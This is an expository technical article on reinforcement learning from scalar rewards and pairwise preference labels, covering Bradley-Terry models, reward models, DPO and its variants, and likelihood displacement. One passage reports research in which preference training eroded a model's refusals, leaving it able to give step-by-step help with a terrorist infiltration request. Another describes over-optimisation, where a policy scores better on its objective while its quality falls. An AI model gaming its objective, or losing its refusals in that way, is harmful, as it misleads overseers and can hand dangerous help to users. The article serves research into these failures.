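# Combining scalar rewards and pairwise preference labels in one reinforcement learning objective

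## Numeric rewards, pairwise labels and the two-stage pipeline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from feedback on its actions rather than from a set of correct answers. The feedback mostly comes in two forms. A scalar reward is a number for how good one action, response or trajectory was, such as a game score, the distance a robot covered, or a rating of four stars out of five. A pairwise preference label is a judgement that one of two options is better, with no indication of how much better. Engineers have usually built separate methods for each. The alternative is to train the system directly on a single loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that combines both kinds of feedback.

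### States, policies and values

At each moment the system faces a state s, such as the position of a robot's joints or the text of a user's prompt, and takes an action a, such as a set of motor commands or a whole written response. The policy, π(a|s), is the trained system itself, seen as a probability distribution over actions in each state. A whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, τ. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

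R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(τ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The Q-values are unknown in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them from scalar rewards. After each step, the training program compares the critic's estimate for (s, a) with the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference. The policy, called the actor, then shifts towards actions with high estimates.

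The setup is simpler for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the state as the prompt and the action as the complete response, and note that many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others. A trajectory is then one step long, and the Q-value of a response is its expected reward.

Maximising return and nothing else drives the policy towards always taking whichever action looks best, which is a poor idea while the estimates are still wrong. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning therefore pays the policy a bonus for randomness. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, built a widely used robot-control algorithm, soft actor-critic or SAC, on this objective:

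maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

H is the entropy, which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary objective. The critic in SAC learns "soft" Q-values, which include the entropy bonuses of later steps along with the rewards.

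Language-model training uses a different restraint. It keeps the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual form, for a prompt x and a response y:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts weight on responses that were rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the KL divergence equals a constant minus the entropy, so in a one-step problem the objectives with an entropy bonus and a KL penalty have the same solution whenever λ = β.

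### What a score carries and what a comparison carries

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number from 1 to 10 assigned to one piece of behaviour, and a comparison as an ordering of two pieces of behaviour, in which the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equal.

A numeric reward has a magnitude, so it can express that one answer was slightly better than another, or that both were terrible. But magnitudes are meaningful only on a consistent scale, and people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, so a 4 from one annotator didn't mean the same as a 4 from another. Comparisons produced somewhat more agreement. Individual rankings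 correlated with the group consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923 under comparison, and between 0.714 and 0.870 under scoring. Annotators still differed in how often they declared ties when comparing, from never to 25.7% of the time.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants often gave different ratings to simulated robot movements with similar returns. Policies trained on those ratings still did only slightly worse than policies trained on consistent simulated ratings.

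Differences in the scale of rewards can make numeric scores hard to learn from, even when the scores are exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) includes experiments in which the learner received the true total reward of each clip of behaviour. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better. The paper attributes this to the size of the rewards, which varied so much that predicting the exact numbers was a hard regression problem. On Atari games, where rewards were reduced to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback worked consistently better.

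Comparisons can also be easier to give than scores. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently, and their contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long. With texts or videos, comparing may be harder than rating. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) observe that a person making a comparison has to hold two items in mind at once, while a rating often takes a single click. For example, it is easy to rate a piece of climate denial as harmful, but much harder to decide which of two sound explanations of climate change deserves more recommendations. The comparison is more informative, though, because ratings saturate when many good items get the top score and can no longer be told apart. Most of the published findings that Fageot and colleagues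 cite favour comparisons, but they argue for collecting both, partly because ratings are too abundant to waste.

A pairwise label records which response is better, but not how good either one is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an annotator prefers one response to another, both may be good, both may be bad, or one may be good and the other poor. A sensible learner would imitate both responses in the first case and unlearn both in the second, but it can't distinguish the cases from the label alone. The paper therefore adds the rating gap, which is the numeric score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gap shows how far apart the two responses are, but the individual scores are still needed to determine how good each one is.

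Developers of code assistants commonly have both signals. Automated tests score every program on the same scale, such as the number of tests passed out of ten. Users see two programs for the same request and pick one. Neither signal makes the other redundant, because two programs can pass every test while one has an interface that nobody would want to use, and a user can prefer one of two programs when neither works. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes two separate lines of research, one that uses the results of running the code as the reward in reinforcement learning and another that trains on preference pairs.

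*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected users' votes on pairs of programs. Its platform runs both programs and lets users try them before voting, since it is often impossible to tell from the source code alone which of two web pages will be better. The model ranking used 4,731 votes. Users could answer that the first program was better, that the second was better, that they tied, or that both were bad. A "both bad" vote gives information about absolute quality that a plain comparison lacks, but the statistical model treated it as a tie.

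### The Bradley-Terry model

The statistical model in question goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, and nearly all work on preference labels starts from it. Each option has a hidden value v, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their values:

P(A ≻ B) = σ( κ [ v(A) − v(B) ] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The number κ measures how consistent the annotator is. At κ = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as κ grows they choose the better option more reliably. Many papers leave κ out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and rescaling the values to compensate. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

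In a small example with one state, three actions A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0. With κ = 1, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time, and prefers B to C equally often because both gaps in value are 1. The annotator prefers A to C, where the gap is 2, with probability σ(2), or 88% of the time. With κ = 3, these figures would be 95% for a gap of 1 and 99.8% for a gap of 2.

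Magnitudes come from many labels on the same or similar pairs, since no single label contains one. If A beats C more often than it beats B, then C is further behind A than B is. A perfectly consistent annotator would prefer A every time in both comparisons, so the labels would give only the order of the three actions. Some inconsistency is therefore useful, provided it has the form the model assumes.

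Even unlimited preference data cannot determine the offset or scale of the values. Only differences between values enter the formula, so values of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −7, −8 and −9, and a set of excellent answers can produce the same labels as a set of terrible ones. Doubling κ while halving every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Real annotators also make mistakes at some steady rate, however obvious the answer, but under the formula an error becomes almost impossible when the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random. In the example, this lowers A's win rate over C from 88% to 84%, and it caps every win rate at 95%.

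### The two-stage pipeline

The standard way to train on such labels is to turn them back into numbers first. Developers fit a reward model, a separate network that can score new outputs, and then use reinforcement learning to optimise the policy against it. They collect the pairs before either stage. For a language model, they usually start from a model already fine-tuned on good examples, which will also serve as the reference policy, and sample two responses to each prompt. People then mark the one they prefer. Most of their answers are hard labels, which treat the winner as certain. A soft label gives the probability that each option wins. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as an even split between the two options and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare.

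In the first stage the developer fits the reward model r_φ, where φ stands for the network's adjustable weights, by maximum likelihood. That means choosing the weights under which the observed labels are as probable as possible, or equivalently making this loss as small as possible:

L(φ) = −average over all pairs of log σ( r_φ(winner) − r_φ(loser) )

If the reward model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, the pair adds 0.31 to the total loss; if it scores the winner 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31. Suppose that 1,000 annotators compare A with B and 731 choose A. A fitted gap of 3 would make those 731 labels very probable, but the other 269 so improbable that the average loss would be 0.86. A gap of 1, which is also the true gap, gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.58. The labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work set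 it by shifting the rewards so that they average zero, which in the example would change 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0 and −1.

The second stage holds the reward model fixed and trains the policy on the KL-regularised objective above. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β times log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] as a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The usual algorithm for updating the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step. For example, suppose the reference policy takes each of the three actions a third of the time and β = 1. A policy that always takes A has an average reward of 1 and an average penalty of 1.10, for a net result of −0.10. A policy that takes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% has an average reward of 0.60 and an average penalty of 0.30, for a net result of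 +0.30. Adding a constant to all three rewards would raise both results equally, so the missing level does not matter here.

The pipeline in its modern form dates from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, although they credit earlier researchers with the same basic approach on much smaller problems. In their version, the policy kept acting while people compared short clips of its behaviour and the reward model updated on their answers. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Liu and colleagues describe the two-stage scheme as the standard framework for language models, alongside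 one-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

None of this yet gives a developer with test scores and user votes a way to use them together. Adding them up naively won't do, because they are in different units: a test score of 0.9 has no fixed place on a scale that the labels determine only up to a shift and a stretch. Researchers have tried several ways of merging the two:

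- Turn the rewards into labels. A critic estimates the value of two actions, the higher estimate names the winner, and the policy trains on the resulting pair just as it would on a human judgement. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, take this route.
- Put the rating gap inside the preference loss, as Viano and colleagues do, so that the size of the gap changes how far apart the policy should push the two responses.
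- Sum two terms, one that falls as the policy earns more scalar reward and one that falls as it predicts the preference labels better, with a weight to set the balance between them.

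## How a policy's log-probabilities predict preferences

All three routes include a preference term, the part of the loss that measures how well the policy accounts for the labels. The two-stage pipeline trains a separate network to supply the values in the Bradley-Terry model, but a policy already gives every action a number, namely its probability. The preference term takes the logarithm of that probability as the action's value and scales it by a positive number β:

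P_π(a ≻ b | s) = σ( β [ log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) ] ) = π(a|s)^β / ( π(a|s)^β + π(b|s)^β )

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, just as it is for a reward model:

L(π) = −average over all pairs of log σ( β [ log π(winner|s) − log π(loser|s) ] )

Khorasani and colleagues train their Dual-Feedback Actor on this loss, but they write α for what is β here, and β for the annotator's consistency, which is κ here.

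With β = 1, the formula gives the probability that the policy takes a, given that it takes either a or b. A policy that takes A 60% of the time and B 20% of the time therefore predicts that annotators will prefer A in 75% of comparisons. With β = 0.5 the same policy predicts 63%, and with β = 2 it predicts 90%. The smaller β is, the larger the ratio between the two actions' probabilities must be to predict the same preference rate.

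Training on a label raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The strength of this update is β times the probability that the policy gave to the opposite label. It is therefore 0.05β for a label that the policy predicted with 95% probability, and 0.95β for one that it predicted with 5% probability.

### Deriving the version with a reference policy

Rafailov and colleagues arrived at a similar loss from the second stage of the pipeline, where the policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt x, that objective is

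Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r is the same as β log exp(r/β). This gives

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), turns them into a proper probability distribution:

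π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is now β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works in reverse, and gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

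r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a prediction that needs only the probabilities of the two responses under two policies:

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( β log[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] − β log[ π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x) ] )

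DPO minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels under this formula. Each of its two terms is the implicit reward of one response. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the reference terms cancel and the formula reduces to the reference-free one.

In the example from the previous section, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. Its implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These are the true rewards minus log Z, which is 1.31, so the differences between them are correct. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits a set of Bradley-Terry preferences differs from some policy's implicit rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the labels nor the optimal policy, so using implicit rewards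 in DPO loses nothing that the labels could have determined.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this by training one small policy with DPO and another by directly maximising the true reward with a KL penalty. The two policies came out the same. When they added the same penalty on large parameters to both objectives, the policies diverged, and the gap widened as the penalty grew. Real training always has constraints of this kind, such as limited network capacity or early stopping, so the derivation alone can't explain why DPO often works well.

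### A separate term for the reference policy

DPO compares the trained policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of what a language model can write. Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Schuurmans (2026), in *Soft Preference Optimization*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, argue that this is the wrong place for a restraint. The labels already say what the policy should do with those responses, and the policy most needs restraint on the responses that nobody compared. Their loss keeps the reference-free preference term and adds the KL divergence as a term of its own:

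L(π) = −(1/β) · average over all pairs of log σ( β [ log π(winner|x) − log π(loser|x) ] ) + KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The KL term covers the policy's whole output distribution. Estimating it requires sampling responses from the policy, which is slow, so the algorithm generates a batch at intervals and reuses it until the next one. Sharifnassab and colleagues identify this slow sampling as the method's main limitation.

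The separation also means that β no longer has to set both the strength of the KL restraint and the sharpness of the final policy, as it does in DPO. A DPO developer who has enough data to do without the restraint, and so sets β near zero, gets a policy that gives almost the same answer every time. In Soft Preference Optimization, the developer can drop the KL term without changing β. With enough data, the preference term alone then leads to a policy proportional to exp(r/β), which still varies its answers.

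The 2024 version of *Soft Preference Optimization* reports a test on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 Turbo judging each trained model's answers against the starting model's. The basic method won 60.8% of comparisons and DPO won 59.2%. A variant that gave less weight to pairs in which both responses were improbable won 61.6%. When the KL term covered only the responses in the dataset, the win rate was 59.7% or 59.9%, depending on how the term was computed. Replacing the KL term with a common substitute, which rewards high probability for the preferred response, lowered the win rate to 54.1%. Each figure is the best over several passes through the data. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is around 1.7 percentage points. The advantage over DPO could easily be chance, but the 54.1% result is too low for chance to explain.

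Hu and colleagues propose a loss of the same kind, with β fixed at 1 and the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π). They tested it on three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, with almost no weight on the reference policy. Their loss closely recovered those proportions, while DPO converged on giving the top response every time.

### What the loss recovers

Khorasani and colleagues drop the KL term altogether and ask where the preference term leads on its own. Their Theorem 5.2 concerns a single state s with n possible actions. Let ℓ_a stand for log π(a|s), and let Q_a be the soft-optimal Q-value of action a, which is its soft Q-value when the best policy for the entropy-regularised objective makes all later choices. The true label probabilities and the policy's predictions are then

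P*_ab = σ( κ (Q_a − Q_b) ) and P_ab = σ( β (ℓ_a − ℓ_b) )

With unlimited labels on uniformly sampled pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/n²) Σ_{a,b} P*_ab log P_ab

The first step is to find the gradient. Changing ℓ_k affects only the pairs that contain action k, and each pair appears in both orders. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and adding up the two orders gives

∂L/∂ℓ_k = −(β/n²) Σ_{b≠k} ( P*_kb − P_kb )

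Second, we set this to zero for every action. At such a stationary point, the policy's predicted total wins for action k over all opponents equal the action's actual total. The requirement that probabilities sum to one adds no further condition, because adding the same constant to every ℓ leaves the loss unchanged.

Equal totals don't guarantee that each pairwise prediction is correct, since too many predicted wins over one opponent could offset too few over another. The published proof has a gap here. It subtracts one action's condition from another's and then drops the terms that involve any third action, although nothing in the argument makes those terms cancel. The conclusion is still correct, and to prove it, let k be the action with the largest βℓ − κQ. Then β(ℓ_k − ℓ_b) ≥ κ(Q_k − Q_b) for every opponent b, so P_kb ≥ P*_kb. The differences P_kb − P*_kb are nonnegative and sum to zero,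 so each is zero. Therefore βℓ − κQ is the same for every action, and every pairwise prediction matches the true probability.

It follows that ℓ_a = c + (κ/β) Q_a for some constant c. A reward model would be stuck here, because labels cannot determine its offset. A policy isn't, because only one value of c makes the probabilities sum to one. The unique minimiser is

π(a|s) = exp( (κ/β) Q_a ) / Σ_b exp( (κ/β) Q_b )

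Khorasani and colleagues also show that the loss curves upwards in every direction except a uniform shift of all the ℓ values, which is impossible under the same rule. Training a tabular policy therefore cannot get stuck at any other point.

The policy that maximises the average Q-value plus λ times the entropy is proportional to exp(Q/λ), by the same calculation that produced π* above. It equals π* when λ = β/κ. Under the theorem's assumptions, preference labels alone therefore lead to the policy that soft actor-critic would learn from scalar rewards. The result also holds if the labels follow a critic's current estimates instead of the true Q-values. Minimising the loss is then the same as one step of policy improvement in soft actor-critic, so the Dual-Feedback Actor can train on labels it makes from rewards.

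In the running example the Q-values are 2, 1 and 0. With κ = 1 and β = 0.5, the weights are e⁴, e² and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The policy takes A 7.39 times as often as B. The square root of 7.39 is 2.72, and 2.72/3.72 is 0.73, so the policy reproduces the 73% of annotators who prefer A to B. Other settings give different policies:

| κ | β | λ = β/κ | A | B | C | Predicted preference for A over B |
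|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 95% |

The first two policies fit the same labels equally well and differ only in the developer's choice of β. The third differs from the second because the annotators are more consistent. A developer chooses β but doesn't know κ, and can't separate κ from the scale of the values using labels alone, so the amount of randomness in the final policy depends partly on who did the labelling. Scalar rewards could help because they fix the scale of the values, which makes it possible to estimate κ.

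The theorem needs four assumptions, besides unlimited labels:

- The policy is tabular, which means that it has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state.
- Every action has a probability above zero.
- The pairs are a uniform sample of all possible pairs of actions.
- The labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose values are the soft-optimal Q-values.

Uniform sampling matters least. Khorasani and colleagues suggest giving common pairs less weight, and Sharifnassab and colleagues prove that any sampling scheme that gives every pair some chance of appearing leads to the same kind of minimiser.

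The assumption about the labels is much stronger. An annotator comparing two robot movements would have to judge everything that follows from each, assuming the robot acts optimally from then on, and even count the entropy bonuses. The preferences also may not fit any set of values. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Every action then wins equally often in total, so the loss is lowest for a policy that takes all three equally often and predicts 50% for every pair. Khorasani and colleagues point out that their algorithm runs without the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the guarantee depends on it.

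A language model has far too many possible responses for a tabular policy. It has to use the same parameters for all of them, so training on a label for one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

### Labels that never disagree

The 73% in the example comes from many annotators, some of whom chose B. Suppose instead that every label agrees with the order A, B, C. Each pair contributes −log σ(β × gap in log-probability) to the loss, which is positive for any finite gap and shrinks as the gap widens, so the loss has no finite minimiser. With β = 0.5, the policy of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 has an average loss of 0.25 on these labels. A policy that takes A 99.995% of the time, with log-probability gaps of 10 between A and B and 10 between B and C, has an average loss of 0.0045, and wider gaps would lower it further. The updates get smaller as the predictions approach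 certainty, but they keep moving the policy towards always taking A. In terms of the theorem, κ is infinite and λ is zero.

A reference policy doesn't prevent this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ratio of probabilities that an ideal DPO policy would reach when a proportion p of annotators prefer the winner:

π(winner|x) / π(loser|x) = [ π_ref(winner|x) / π_ref(loser|x) ] × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

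When p is 0.5, the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. When p is 1, the ratio is infinite for any reference policy and any β. Hu and colleagues note that some public datasets have two responses and one label for each prompt, so the observed p is always 1, even where a second annotator might well have disagreed. They conclude that policies trained with DPO on such data stay near the reference policy only because of incidental limits such as early stopping.

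The most direct remedy is to collect or estimate soft labels. If the label gives A a 0.9 probability of beating B, the loss is lowest when the policy also predicts 0.9. With β = 0.5 and no reference policy, the policy then generates A 81 times as often as B, which is a large ratio but a finite one. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels differently, to scale down each pair's effect on the policy, so that a pair of equally good responses has almost none. In its experiments, a language model simulated the soft labels. Training on them gave better results than training on hard labels and reduced over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its actual quality falls.

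Adding near-ties with hard labels is a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and treated the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tie. When they added the ties to DPO's training data with a winner marked in each, the policy stayed closer to the reference policy, but its translations got worse. Summarisation also got worse. They avoided this loss in quality by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with older statistical models that give ties their own probability.

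Another remedy replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed and Hu and colleagues analyse, uses the loss

( log[ π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x) ] − log[ π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises the policy for overshooting it. With β = 0.5, the target is 1 for every pair. The three targets in the example conflict because the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two. With a uniform reference policy, the loss is lowest when the gaps are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, and the policy chooses A 56% of the time, B 29% and C 15%. The optimal gaps are therefore finite even though the labels never disagree. Hu and colleagues prove that IPO's policy stays between the reference policy and a deterministic one in cases where DPO's doesn't. IPO's policy still becomes deterministic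 as β goes to zero.

A separate KL term can also help, but its direction matters. The divergence that Hu and colleagues use becomes infinite if the policy stops giving a response that the reference policy can give, so it always rules out a deterministic policy. The KL term in Soft Preference Optimization stays finite in that case. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the labels always favour the first. With β = 1, the total loss is lowest when the policy gives the second response about 22% of the time. With β = 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the policy never gives the second response (0.69, compared with 0.94 when it gives it 10% of the time). The claim that β keeps responses varied therefore depends on labels that reflect real disagreement.

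### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Suppose a language model initially gives the preferred response a probability of 20%, the rejected one 10%, and all others combined 70%. After DPO training with β = 1, these probabilities are 5%, 0.5% and 94.5%. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.18 because the rejected response lost 95% of its probability, while the preferred one lost 75%.

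A drop in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. In the running example, B beats C in 73% of comparisons, but a policy that starts out uniform should still lower B from 33% to 12% because A is better than both. The labels on A show that the probability should move to A. A language model usually has labels on only two responses to a prompt, and the loss doesn't determine which of the other responses will gain probability.

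*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that preference training could move probability from the preferred response to responses with the opposite meaning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts one of its cases, in which someone asks Gemma 2B how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, step by step. The model refused at first, but DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could end up complying.

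Shared parameters are a large part of the explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a single DPO update on one pair. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, but responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. These side effects accumulate over a large dataset, and lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of a similar one. *Unintentional Unalignment* likewise traces the worst failures to pairs whose two responses are similar. It measures similarity from the model's internal representations of the responses, and finds that leaving out the pairs with the highest similarity scores can prevent the loss of refusals.

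*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) finds a further cause in the loss itself. For each response, let t be its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL penalty is the sum of t log t over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. The term t log t is zero at t = 1 and negative between 0 and 1, with its lowest point at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The sum over all responses can't go below zero, because a fall in one probability means a rise in others. But the paper proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, lowering the probabilities of all these responses can reduce the penalty. As long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward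 as those in it, which is nearly always true, every optimal solution leaves the responses in the dataset, including preferred ones, with at most 37% of their reference probability. Training may not reach such a solution, but the DPO loss doesn't distinguish it from the intended one.

Pipano and colleagues therefore replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. Their method, SquaredPO, still uses a logistic loss despite its name. Its implicit reward is (β/t) log t instead of β log t. If the policy halves the probability of the rejected response and leaves that of the preferred one unchanged, the implicit reward gap is 1.39β, compared with 0.69β under DPO, so the policy can satisfy a label without lowering the rejected response's probability as much. If the preferred response loses probability, its implicit reward falls faster than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama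 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

*ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during the training of models that process both images and text. Under DPO, the preferred response's reward rose briefly and then declined steadily, while the rejected response's reward also fell. *ACPO* constrains the two rewards differently, so that the preferred response's reward stays roughly steady and most of the change occurs in the rejected one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) instead places DPO within a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another.

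Keeping the preferred response's probability steady is right only if the response is good, which a scalar reward can show but a pairwise label can't.

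## Comparing whole trajectories instead of single choices

The single-state theorem assumes that annotators compare two actions in the same state. Often they compare something longer, such as two videos of a robot or two finished essays. The preference term handles these by adding up log-probabilities. If a policy takes three actions in a row with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.2, and log 0.2 is the sum of the three separate logarithms. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, Khorasani and colleagues predict the label with

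P_π(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( β [ log π(τ₁) − log π(τ₂) ] ), where log π(τ) = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, as before. The sum covers only the policy's choices and leaves out the probabilities of the environment's responses, which training can't change.

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, use the version of the loss with a reference policy to adapt agents that play Minecraft. They run an agent on a task about a hundred times, treat the trajectories with the highest total reward as winners and those with the lowest as losers, and train only the vector that encodes the agent's goal. Across 17 tasks, one agent's scores rose by an average of 72% and another's by 82%. The loss can work well in practice, but the resulting policy depends on what the labels measure.

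### When log-probabilities match returns

Researchers usually assume that annotators compare returns and prefer τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ( κ [ R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) ] ). The loss then leads to the optimal policy only if the difference in that policy's log-probabilities between any two trajectories is proportional to the difference in their returns.

Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, which is the return to expect from there under the optimal policy, entropy bonuses included. It equals λ log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/λ ). The optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/λ), so

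log π*(a|s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / λ

If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Therefore

λ log π*(aₜ|sₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Adding this up along a trajectory cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The value of the final state is zero if the task ends there, which leaves

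λ log π*(τ) = R(τ) − V(s₀)

Two trajectories that start from the same state share V(s₀), so it cancels when they are compared. The policy's predictions match the labels when λ = β/κ, the same relation as for single actions.

For example, suppose a robot can go left and finish at once with a reward of 1, or go right and then choose between two doors that each give a reward of 1. With λ = 1, the optimal policy goes right two-thirds of the time and then picks each door half the time, so each of the three routes has a probability of one-third. The logarithm of that probability is −1.10, which equals the return of 1 minus the starting state's value of 2.10.

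### Text generation

Language models meet these conditions almost exactly. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses this setup, with no discounting and no further reward after the token that ends the response.

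Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to settle an oddity in DPO. The original derivation treats a whole response as one action, while the reinforcement learning in the two-stage pipeline works token by token. With a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the telescoping sum becomes

R(y) = V(x) + β Σₜ log[ π*(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

V(x) cancels just as β log Z(x) did in the original derivation, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. Searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy is therefore the same as searching for the text with the highest penalised reward. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15% over keeping only one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

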